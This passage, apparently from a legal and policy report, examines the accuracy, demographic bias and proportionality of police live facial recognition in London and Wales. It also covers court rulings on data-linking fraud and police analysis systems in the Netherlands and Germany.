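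The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the police had a lower false alert rate than the laboratory even before they raised it. From January to early September 2024, mostly at a threshold of 0.6, they recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, compared with the laboratory's one in 6,000. The police watchlists may have been shorter then. The laboratory had also told its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and had recruited many more Black and Asian people than a typical London crowd contains. Nearly all the false matches in the test involved Black or Asian volunteers, so recruiting more of them would have raised the laboratory's overall rate.

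The way the police record alerts may also keep their figure down. By 7 September the 2026 log contained 13 confirmed false alerts and nearly 40 alerts that the force counted as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was, perhaps after losing sight of them. The log also has a column for unconfirmed false alerts, but every entry in it by then was zero. A few alerts fall into none of the categories, including three at King's Cross on 16 May that all led to arrests. Even if every unconfirmed alert was wrong, there would have been only about 50 false alerts in more than 200 deployments, so false alerts in London seem to be rare.

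The way a force records false alerts can also inflate their number. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) lists a single false alert for 2025, which occurred when the system matched one of the force's own officers while the team was setting up.

### What a higher threshold costs

Reducing false alerts means missing more matches. The police cannot count missed matches in the street, because they don't know when a wanted person has walked past unrecognised, so the evidence comes from tests. The table gives Mansfield's results with one set of face-detection settings. With looser settings, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers at 0.6 instead of 85%, and produced twelve false alerts instead of ten.

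| Similarity threshold | Sought people recognised | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | People falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 | 22 Black, 8 Asian, 3 white |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 | 11 Black, 4 Asian |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 4 Black, 2 Asian |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | 1 Black |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | None |

At the threshold London now uses, the system missed about one in five of the people it was looking for. It probably misses more in practice, because the laboratory had good photographs of the volunteers, taken around the time of the deployments, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Crowds probably also block the camera's view of shorter people. On the busiest day of the test, with the threshold at 0.6, the system recognised 91% of people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people.

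A force that lowered the threshold to 0.56 would find more of the people it wanted, but it would also stop more innocent people, most of whom would be Black. Whether to accept more missed matches in exchange for fewer wrongful stops is a policy choice. Police can use accuracy tests only to estimate how many of each error to expect under each option.

### Errors by race, sex and age

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks in the laboratory's test but were two-thirds of the 33 people falsely matched at 0.56, a difference too large to put down to chance. White volunteers made 45% of the walks and were three of the 33. The 33 included 16 women and 17 men, and more than half were aged 21 to 30.

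Mansfield rated the system "equitable" at 0.6 and above. One of his criteria was that any difference between groups should not be statistically significant, meaning that it could plausibly be due to chance. A small test can meet that criterion because it has too little data. At 0.6 the system falsely matched seven volunteers, four Asian and three Black, which is too few to establish a difference or to rule one out. The laboratory also used still photographs to estimate error rates for a list of 10,000 with the racial make-up of London arrests. At 0.6 it expected a false match in about one in 4,300 searches for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women, but in fewer than one in 10,000 for white people and for Asian women.

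In Thompson and Carlo's case, the police evidence described the study as finding no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this description. It is accurate for thresholds of 0.6 and above, but the judges were not shown the study itself. The force has also claimed publicly that the study supports bias-free use, but an expert rejected that claim in August 2025, according to a news report listed in the OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025).

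The system also missed some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. It recognised 84% of people under 21 and 93% of those over 42. This age gap is hard to interpret because most of the young volunteers were police cadets who came on the busiest day. It would still matter to a force searching for missing children, who are often short as well.

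Results from use on the street are more worrying. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the London system issued false alerts about ten people, eight of whom were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The sample is small but still informative. If a third of the people scanned were Black, and everyone scanned was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about one time in 300. Even if half were Black, which is well above their share of London's population, it would happen about one time in 18.

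There is probably a real disparity, but the software may not be the only cause. People tend to be mistaken for others of the same race, so a watchlist with many Black faces will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch made a similar point to South West Londoner, which also found that nearly half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average. Someone who has been wrongly stopped has little reason to care about the cause, but the police need to know it because correcting the software will not correct the watchlist.

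### Tests of retrospective search

In Mansfield's test of retrospective search, the London software ranked the right person first every time, among more than 178,000 images. But the right person was always in the database. A detective with a picture of an unknown burglar does not know whether the burglar is in the database. The system Mansfield tested uses no threshold for these searches, so if the burglar is missing, it still returns the people who look most like him, none of whom committed the burglary.

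A score threshold would help, but it would not completely separate correct matches from wrong ones. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score for a wrong match was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, the correct match scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes.

Police forces across the UK search their shared Police National Database with different software, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and this time found bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the problem, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office says in its *Summary accuracy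 and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that it is confident police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, but also that ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate. That confidence depends on officers catching the errors, which is separate from the software's accuracy.

In October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reported on replacement software for a new national search service. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new retrospective algorithm, apparently this one, as highly accurate and "without bias", and says forces can start using it in 2027. No test can establish that an algorithm is without bias. At best, the testers found no difference that they could detect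 with the people and settings they used.

The government has also promised to require independent bias testing of all the technology that police use. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 footage to test Corsight's Apollo 4, another live system. Reusing the same test makes products easier to compare, but the results then depend on the same few hundred volunteers on five sunny days. Even if a product produces no false alerts about them, the police will still need records from real deployments to find out how rare its errors are and whom they affect.

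### How many people the police scan to find one

Arturo Lonighi, a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, analysed the same 130 London deployments. On average, the police identified 0.06% of the people on the watchlist. The average watchlist had 15,537 people, so that is about nine people identified per deployment, or roughly 1,200 in all. The police scanned 1,707,194 faces, or about 1,400 for each person identified. Because 0.06% is a rounded figure, the true number could be between about 1,300 and 1,500.

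The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) puts the number of faces scanned over the year at more than three million, or at least 3,100 for each arrest. The group also objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some of them were under court orders, and checking on such people is one of the policy's purposes, so an alert that leads to no arrest is not necessarily a failure.

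On suitability, a court would probably accept that the tool helps the police locate people they are looking for, since it found nine in an afternoon. The later steps of the test address how much it matters that the police scanned about 13,000 people to find those nine. The 0.06% figure is a reason to question the watchlists, since more than 99.9% of the people on a typical list did not turn up or went unrecognised. A shorter list of people with some connection to the area might find nearly as many.

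### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the police used live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. They scanned more than 470,000 faces in 24 operations and made 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was down 21%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

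The arrests are fairly good evidence that the cameras help to find people. One of those arrested was a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years, so ordinary methods had failed. It is harder to say how many of the others the police would have found soon anyway. At the halfway point, three-quarters of those arrested lived in Croydon, and officers might have caught some of them at home. The force says live facial recognition is much quicker than door-to-door enquiries, but it has not published the comparison. The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is also hard to judge without knowing how many officers were there.

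The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, so the cameras were on for only about 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime for the rest of the time, by taking prolific offenders off the street or by making others nervous. But a comparison of one place before and after a change cannot separate the effect of the change from everything else that happened there, and in Croydon there was a good deal else:

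- Crime was already falling elsewhere. Violence with injury fell 18.3% across London in 2024/25, the year before the pilot, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Annual Governance Statement*, and the force gave no figure for a similar area without the cameras.
- Croydon already had live facial recognition. The force had been bringing it there in vans since 2024, and had made roughly 140 arrests with it before the pilot, going by the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. The pilot therefore compared more facial recognition with less.
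- Every operation also put specialist and neighbourhood officers on the street, who might have deterred crime without any cameras.
- The police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places picked after a bad spell tend to improve on their own, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

The change could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the force published percentages without the number of offences. If there were 100 offences against women and girls in the earlier period, a change of 21% or more in either direction would occur more than one time in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. If there were 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

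Officials have still relied on these figures. In June 2026 the force cited Croydon to justify its planned cameras in the West End and Soho, and the Home Office repeated the 10.5% when it announced its plans for new laws in November. The force had promised an evaluation of the pilot, but it does not seem to have published one. The police also say that the technology lets them do more for public safety than they otherwise could, but the same money might have paid for more detectives. They have not published the technology's full costs, so Zoë Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that nobody can test their claim.

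### What a controlled trial would need

A controlled trial would compare similar places with and without the cameras. The police could take 40 hotspots, pair those with similar crime levels, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets facial recognition for six months. Random choice stops the force from favouring places where crime is about to fall anyway. Both groups would need the same number of extra officers for the same hours, because otherwise the trial would measure the effect of having more police.

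The force would have to decide in advance which crimes to count and where. The count should include neighbouring streets, in case offenders move there. Where the aim is to find people, the officers without cameras should work from the same watchlist as those with them. The trial can then compare arrests per officer-hour without crediting the cameras with arrests that officers would have made anyway. Forty places might still be too few to detect a small effect, so the researchers would need to check this using past crime figures before starting.

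None of this would be very hard for the Metropolitan Police, which carried out more than 200 deployments in the first seven months of 2026. The force also plans to speed up the installation of fixed cameras across London from 2027, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. It cannot equip every area at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare areas that have cameras with those still waiting.

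## Testing for less intrusive means and a fair balance

Even a tool that reliably finds wanted people is disproportionate if the police could find them by less intrusive means, or if finding them does not justify the effect on everyone else. Section 6 of the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live facial recognition requires a senior officer to consider both points before authorising a deployment. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged other parts of the policy in court, but Holgate and Farbey record that the claimants' lawyer had no criticism of section 6. The Metropolitan Police expected to publish an updated policy by March 2026, and according to its website, the current one remains in force during the review.

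### The London policy's three stages

The authorising officer first works out whose rights the deployment would affect. The policy tells officers to assume that it affects the private life of everyone who passes the cameras, everyone on the watchlist and everyone whom officers approach after an alert. How seriously it does so depends on the place and the time. People expect less privacy on a busy street in central London than in a quiet suburban park, and they may expect more at a sports ground when it is a private members' club than when it hosts a big ticketed match. The policy treats some places as inherently sensitive, because being there can reveal something about a person:

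- medical sites, such as clinics, hospitals and doctors' surgeries;
- polling stations, and places where people go to see their elected representatives;
- churches, mosques and other religious buildings;
- care homes;
- schools, and anywhere else that children often go;
- centres that give legal advice.

An officer can still place cameras near one of the listed locations but needs a better reason to do so. The officer also has to consider whether the cameras might discourage people from worshipping or protesting, for instance when a demonstration is due to pass through a crime hotspot, and whether they would affect one group more than others.

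The assessment then has three stages:

1. **Is the deployment likely to achieve a policing objective?** The officer needs crime data, intelligence or operational experience to show why it fits one of the policy's permitted uses.
2. **Could the police achieve the objective in another way that affects people's rights less?** If they could, the officer should not authorise the deployment.
3. **Does the deployment strike a fair balance?** The officer considers how far it would achieve the objective, how it compares with the alternatives, whether it would reassure people that they can exercise their rights safely, and how much it would interfere with rights. The more serious the interference, and the more people it affects, the less likely the deployment is to be proportionate.

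The policy requires the officer to refuse a deployment they conclude is not proportionate, even if the purpose, watchlist and location all meet the other rules. Once the cameras are on, the Silver Commander, who is in tactical command, must ensure that the deployment remains necessary and proportionate, and can suspend or end it at any time.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, which sets the rules for searching stored images, gives a fuller account of stage 2, in two parts. The officer first asks whether ordinary police methods would be enough, and then whether the police could use facial recognition less intrusively, for example by searching a narrower set of images or keeping them for less time. For live facial recognition, the equivalents would be fewer cameras, shorter hours or a shorter watchlist.

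### An illustration

In this invented example, the police want to park a van with two cameras on a shopping street in outer London that is a hotspot for robbery. The van would be there from 1 pm to 6 pm on a Saturday, when about 2,000 people an hour walk past. The watchlist has 60 names, far fewer than a typical London list. All 60 are robbery suspects or people wanted by the courts, and officers have already visited each person's last known address.

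At stage 1, the authorising officer checks the crime figures, which confirm the hotspot. She also looks at two earlier Saturdays on the same street, when the cameras found three or four people on the list each time. The deployment passes this stage because it will probably find someone on the list.

At stage 2, she considers what else might work. Another afternoon of home visits would probably find one person. Officers on foot can't memorise 60 faces. Searching CCTV after the next robbery might give the police a name, but not where the person is now. None of these would do nearly as well, so she looks for a less intrusive way to use the cameras. On the earlier Saturdays, almost all the matches came after 3 pm, so she cuts the first two hours of scanning, which spares about 4,000 people.

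At stage 3, she weighs the prospect of finding about three people against scanning 6,000 shoppers and a small risk that officers will stop the wrong person. The system deletes the shoppers' data immediately, there are signs at both ends of the street, and shopping there reveals little about anyone, so she authorises the deployment.

Now suppose that a march against a new law will come down the street at 4 pm. The suspects are no easier to find by other means than before, but the police have an obvious less intrusive option, which is to come back the following Saturday. The deployment therefore fails at stage 2, and the officer has to refuse it. She might be able to justify the cameras if the police could not wait, say because they had intelligence that a man wanted for a stabbing planned to attack the marchers. Even then, the watchlist would have to be limited to that man, since the police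 can look for the other people another day.

If there is no march but the van would stand outside a sexual health clinic, the officer can probably solve the problem by moving the van to one of the nearby access routes that the policy allows. If the only workable position is by the clinic door, she should probably refuse, because finding three people a little sooner is a weak reason to make patients hesitate to come.

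At a real protest, the police may never reach this assessment. When asked why it had used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival but not at the Unite the Kingdom rally on 13 September 2025, the Metropolitan Police replied that it had no intelligence suggesting anyone would threaten public safety at the rally. The policy requires such intelligence before the police can use the cameras to protect an event, so the force presumably never had to decide whether using them would be proportionate.

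### How the courts weighed the effect on Ed Bridges

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at the city's Motorpoint Arena in March 2018. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), both sides accepted that the police had a legitimate aim and that the cameras helped to achieve it. The High Court judges said they would examine necessity and fair balance closely because the system processed sensitive data, and they found for the police on both.

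They relied on how limited the two deployments were. The police had used the cameras openly, for a short time and in a small area, to look for particular people. They made two arrests at the first deployment, and at the second they identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The system processed Bridges's face and discarded the data almost instantly. No officer saw any personal information about him or spoke to him.

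When Bridges appealed, his lawyer argued that the High Court should have considered everyone the cameras scanned, not only his client. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), holding that the balance was a matter of judgement, not of "simple multiplication". It found that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that an impact with very little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

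This part of the ruling has less authority than it may seem to, because Bridges had already won on the ground that the rules were too vague. The court did not need to decide on proportionality and did so only because it had heard full argument. Bridges's written case mentioned freedom of expression and assembly but did not develop the point. The judges also accepted that it may well be right to weigh the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, but Bridges had complained about two specific deployments and their effect on him. The 2026 ruling on the London policy did not deal with proportionality, so it does not show how the balance works for a policy as a whole.

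### Whether small harms to many people add up

The Court of Appeal's approach makes the size of the crowd almost irrelevant. If the effect on each person is close to nothing and isn't added up across the crowd, the police can justify scanning six million people as easily as six thousand, provided that they delete the data just as quickly. Because the police count every arrest and present the total as the interest of the community, a court that adds up the benefits but not the effects on individuals will nearly always decide in their favour.

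Some of the harm is also hard to see when a court considers one person at a time. People can normally walk through a city or join a large march without the state checking who they are. A single scan barely affects this anonymity, but routine scanning would end it for everyone. Deterrence is even easier to miss, because people who stay at home are never scanned. If 500 of 5,000 would-be marchers stay away because of the cameras, a court that looks only at the people scanned will consider the 4,500 who came and miss the 500 who lost the most. A 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), warned that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear that the authorities could identify them. The report noted that people at assemblies had traditionally had some protection against being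 singled out.

There is a good case for the Court of Appeal's view, though, because adding up trivial harms can give absurd results. If a million people each wait one second longer at a ticket barrier, they lose more than eleven days in total, but nobody would think this as bad as locking up one innocent person for eleven days. Human rights also belong to individuals, and someone too frightened to march has a serious complaint of her own, which a court could consider without adding up harms to other people. The Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* argues that there could be nothing wrong with posting scores of officers with perfect memories at public gatherings to look for up to 800 wanted people, so the police may as well use a computer that does the job more cheaply.

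This defence works fairly well for two short deployments in Cardiff, but it is less convincing for a technology that the police use every week. No force could afford to post scores of officers on every high street, so until now cost has limited how much surveillance the police could do. Cheap software removes that limit. The defence also relies on people who were put off protesting to go to court and prove it, which few of them will do. An officer can take these people into account much more easily before a deployment.

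The London policy requires officers to consider whether the cameras will keep people away. Under the policy, a deployment is also less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Appeal's remark about multiplication, and it means the police have set themselves a stricter standard than the court did.

### Facial recognition against a peaceful protester

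In August 2019 the Russian authorities charged an activist, Konstantin Kotov, with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. On 23 August Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov, which held a banner saying that he faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. An anti-extremism police unit found photographs and a video of this on a public Telegram channel. The material did not name Glukhin, but the police had identified him within two days. They arrested him at an underground station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that the facial recognition cameras had picked him out.

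Russian law let people demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice.

In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated the applicant's freedom of expression and right to private life, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. Russia had left the Convention by then, but the court could still rule on events before its departure. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law met the quality-of-law requirement, because it seemed to allow the police to process biometric data for any court case, however minor. They decided the case on whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society".

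The judges considered it particularly intrusive to use facial recognition to identify Glukhin from the Telegram images and then to find him on the underground. This required a high level of justification, and the highest for live facial recognition. The data also revealed his political opinions, so it had extra protection. The authorities had very little to justify this intrusion. Russian law did not class the offence as criminal, and nobody claimed that Glukhin had blocked anyone's way, damaged anything or put anyone in danger. The judges added that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could deter people from speaking out and assembling. They found no "pressing social need" for its use against Glukhin.

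The judges did not ask whether the police could have found Glukhin by less intrusive means. They had already held that the prosecution itself violated his freedom of expression, so a less intrusive method would not have helped the government's case much.

The British judges called the effect of live facial recognition negligible and the Strasbourg judges called it particularly intrusive, but they were considering people in different positions. Bridges was a passer-by whose data the system discarded, while the police were looking for Glukhin, and they found, arrested and charged him. The Strasbourg ruling therefore does not settle how much weight to give the other passengers the cameras scanned. There may be many such people in Moscow, where all of the roughly 175,000 CCTV cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020. But the Strasbourg judges did consider the effect on other potential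 protesters, even though one man had brought the case about his own data. This gives some support to those who think the Court of Appeal looked at the harm too narrowly.

The Strasbourg judges did not rule out facial recognition in general, and they accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as forbidding the blanket use of the technology to identify protesters unless there are detailed rules and adequate safeguards. Russia would probably have lost even with better rules, because the judges based their decision on how minor and harmless Glukhin's conduct was.

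### Choosing what to compare the cameras with

Whether the cameras are necessary depends heavily on what the police compare them with. In the hypothetical deployment above, the cameras would scan 6,000 people to find three suspects, or 2,000 for each one found. Crediting the cameras with all three compares them with doing nothing, and by that standard almost any tool that works will look necessary. Without cameras, the police would still look for robbery suspects, and another afternoon of home visits would find one of the three. The cameras therefore add only two, at 3,000 scans each.

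In Bridges's case, the High Court compared the cameras with existing methods. In 37 cases, South Wales Police had used the technology to arrest or otherwise deal with people it had not been able to find by other means. Bridges suggested the police could have put more ordinary CCTV at the arena. The judges disagreed, because CCTV alone cannot show whether anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist.

Using more officers is an alternative that is harder to dismiss. The British Transport Police's *LFR data protection impact assessment stage 2* (2026) lists it first among the options the force should consider before using live facial recognition, followed by retrospective facial recognition. With enough officers, the police could find most of the people on any list, so they would rarely need the cameras if cost did not matter. But a force that treats its current staffing as fixed will usually conclude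 that it does need them. In the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police defended the technology as a help at a time "where money is tight".

The High Court counted savings in police resources as a benefit, and it would be unrealistic to ignore them. It is probably fairer to compare the technology with what the police could do with the same money and officers. Using more officers is not always less intrusive. For example, if the extra officers stopped and searched 50 young men, those men might well have preferred to walk past a camera.

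A shorter watchlist is another alternative. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts* reports that Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, told a House of Lords session that the police must be able to justify including each person by that person's circumstances, and should not add people wholesale by type of crime. Bridges had argued that the police should look only for people wanted for serious crimes. The High Court replied that the names on the list made no difference to Bridges, and that including everyone wanted on a warrant could bring considerable extra benefit.

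That is true of the scan itself, but not of the risk of a false alert, which grows with the list. The people on the list also have rights, and the High Court accepted that adding someone without sufficient reason would probably be unlawful. Shortening the list, however, can make it harder to justify scanning everyone else. If the officer in the illustration cut her list from 60 names to 20, she would reduce the effect on the 40 people removed, but the cameras would still scan 6,000 shoppers and might find one person instead of three. To scan fewer people, she would have to cut the hours, move the cameras or use fewer of them.

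### Who has to show that nothing else would work

In principle, the state has to justify the interference. The High Court said that the police need "cogent and robust reasons" to process sensitive data of this kind, and that anyone affected can call on them to show that the interference was justified on the facts. Official procedures put the same duty on the person who authorises a deployment. Under Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR SOP*, the procedure for Home Office immigration officers, the authorisation has to explain that there are no less intrusive means of achieving the purpose.

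But an officer can explain this without anyone having tried the alternatives. At stage 2, the London policy requires the officer to consider other methods, which she could do by dismissing home visits in a sentence. The 37 cases in South Wales are better evidence, because the police had been unable to find those people by existing methods. A force could produce similar evidence for each deployment by recording when and how officers last looked for each person on the list. This would be easy for a list of 60, but the Metropolitan Police's lists have averaged more than 15,000 names, so it seems unlikely that anyone considers the alternatives for each person on them.

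Whether a court examines less intrusive means can also depend on what the claimant argues. Bridges made no submissions about them on appeal after his suggestion about CCTV failed in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal did not examine the question. Claimants often cannot know what else the police tried, so it is hard for them to argue that something else would have worked.

Glukhin could not even prove that the police had used facial recognition, and Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, partly because they had identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. A court could take a similar approach to necessity and assume that police who have no record of considering less intrusive methods did not consider any. In London, an officer must apply for a deployment in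 writing, on a form that also takes the authorising officer through the proportionality assessment, so a claimant there could at least ask to see what the officer wrote about the alternatives.

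## Applying the test to linked databases and risk scores

Unlike a police force that scans a crowd, an agency that links databases may not need to collect anything new, because public bodies or companies already hold every record. The Dutch government defended a fraud detection system in court by arguing that the system only compared existing facts. But a person's tax return, debts and address can reveal more together than separately. Three European courts have ruled on systems of this kind since 2020, and all three took the intrusion seriously. In each case the judges accepted the aim and thought the system suitable, so the outcome depended on the later steps of the proportionality test.

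### A fraud model that nobody could inspect

The Dutch system was called SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*. The government used it to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges set out how a project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, agreed on a project and asked the social affairs minister to run it.
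2. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Software checked the coded files against a risk model, which was a list of warning signs worth different numbers of points. The rarer the sign, the more points it carried. Anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit.
4. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who looked for errors and decided who was worth investigating.
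5. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each of those people. The report could stay on file for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, fines, health insurance and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would not qualify. One of the few warning signs the government had disclosed was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time.

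A coalition of civil liberties groups, supported by the trade union confederation FNV, sued and lost the first part of the argument. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants did not dispute these figures, and the judges agreed that there was a pressing need to act. The claimants said that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges held that the government did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. The claimants also suggested a less intrusive alternative, checking applications more strictly before paying anyone, but the judges said there was too little evidence that this would deal with the problem.

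The government lost on fair balance, mainly because it would not reveal the risk model or the warning signs, even to the court. It said that people would change their behaviour if they knew what the software looked for. As a result, the government could not prove much of its defence of SyRI, and the judges could not check its claims that the model was a simple decision tree and that the inspectorate had validated the warning signs. They were willing to assume that SyRI did not use self-learning software at the time, but the law would have allowed it.

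The judges were particularly concerned about discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that investigators who look for fraud mostly in poor neighbourhoods will find most of it there, which makes those neighbourhoods look more dishonest than others. The judges did not think that concentrating on such places was always disproportionate. But they saw a risk that the software would associate fraud with low income or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could tell whether it did.

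The secrecy also undermined the human check. The inspectorate's analysts removed hits they thought were wrong, but the judges held that this was not enough because the public didn't know how the analysts decided. The people concerned could not correct mistakes themselves, because the law did not require anyone to tell them about a risk report. A report had no legal effect of its own, and no agency could penalise someone based on it alone. The judges still found that it significantly affected the person, since it marked them as a possible fraudster and several authorities could see it.

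The government's worry about people gaming the system is reasonable. Benefit investigators once compared claimants' water use with their declared living arrangements, and someone who knows that low water use looks suspicious can leave a tap running. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model without "further legal safeguards to compensate", but they did not say that the government had to publish everything, and they refused to order it to disclose the models from two past projects. A government could presumably keep some warning signs secret if an independent body could inspect and test the model.

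The judges also found that nobody independent had reviewed each project as a whole beforehand. Each participating body decided whether its own data were necessary, so no one had to consider what the combined data would reveal. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but left in place the more general power to share data to fight fraud. The government did not appeal. SyRI was separate from the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

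### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and called its version hessenDATA. The platform let officers search several police databases together. Hesse's government argued that separate databases made it too easy to miss signs of a coming crime, and cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU as evidence. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had not yet used it when the case was heard.

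The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes a police platform that automatically took in three databases and also let officers analyse phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. About 2,100 people had access. They used the platform in around 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent offences and 2,000 to avert a danger.

Many of the people in the data had done nothing wrong. One of the three databases was the police's case management system, which includes witnesses, people who report crimes, and people in road accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the system was "uninvolved", because a person becomes involved once a record mentions them. Phone data raised a similar problem, since one request covering the phones near a mast produced around 100,000 pieces of data.

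The judges accepted fairly quickly that the analysis had a legitimate aim, was suitable, and could find things that less intrusive methods could not find as effectively. Their main point was that analysing data can be a separate intrusion from collecting it. German law already restricted how far the police could reuse data for a new purpose, but those rules date from when officers had to read the files themselves, which limited how much they could learn. Software can assemble a picture of a person's movements, habits and relationships that officers could not produce by hand.

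The seriousness of the intrusion depends first on the data. The intrusion is greater if the police can use more data, if the data includes sources such as social networks or intelligence services, or if it covers people whom nobody suspects. Legislators can reduce the intrusion by excluding biometric data, limiting how long data is stored, allowing fewer officers to use the platform, or requiring officers to add files by hand for each case. The intrusion is also smaller if, as in the British facial recognition cases, the software discards non-matches within seconds and the police take no further action.

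The method of analysis also affects how serious the intrusion is. An officer who searches for other records of a suspect's name intrudes relatively little. Letting software look for unusual patterns without a known suspect or event is more serious, because the search itself creates the suspicion. Software that identifies dangerous places is less intrusive than software that rates how dangerous a person is, a use that the AI Act now partly bans. The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems, because it can be hard to establish how such a system reached a result.

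The seriousness of the intrusion then determines what the police need before they can use the analysis:

| Seriousness of the intrusion | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because the software can build detailed profiles of people | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the law restricts the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest to protect |
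| Slight, because officers could realistically have learned the same things by hand, or because the software only identifies places | Compliance with the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough |

To establish an "identifiable danger", the police must have specific facts that show what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. Suppose an informant reports that a named man has bought explosives and has been asking about the security at next month's street festival. This would probably be enough, but knowing from experience that attacks on festivals are more common in summer would not.

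The laws in Hesse and Hamburg hardly specified which data or methods the police could use, so the judges treated the potential intrusion as very serious. Yet the laws allowed analysis in any "justified individual case" to prevent one of a long list of offences, including some acts of preparation, without requiring an identifiable danger. Officers in Hesse said they used the platform only if someone had probably committed a serious offence and similar ones were likely to follow, but the statute did not contain that rule. The officers also assumed that further offences were always likely for some types of crime, and they routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every case.

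The court struck down this part of Hamburg's law. It let Hesse continue until the end of September 2023 at the latest, on stricter conditions. Officers needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious offence, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger lives or the state. They had to explain each use in writing, including why the data were suitable, and could not use data from bugged homes, phone taps or informants. The power to use analysis to avert a danger, which accounted for the other 2,000 cases a year, remained in force because the complainants had not properly challenged it.

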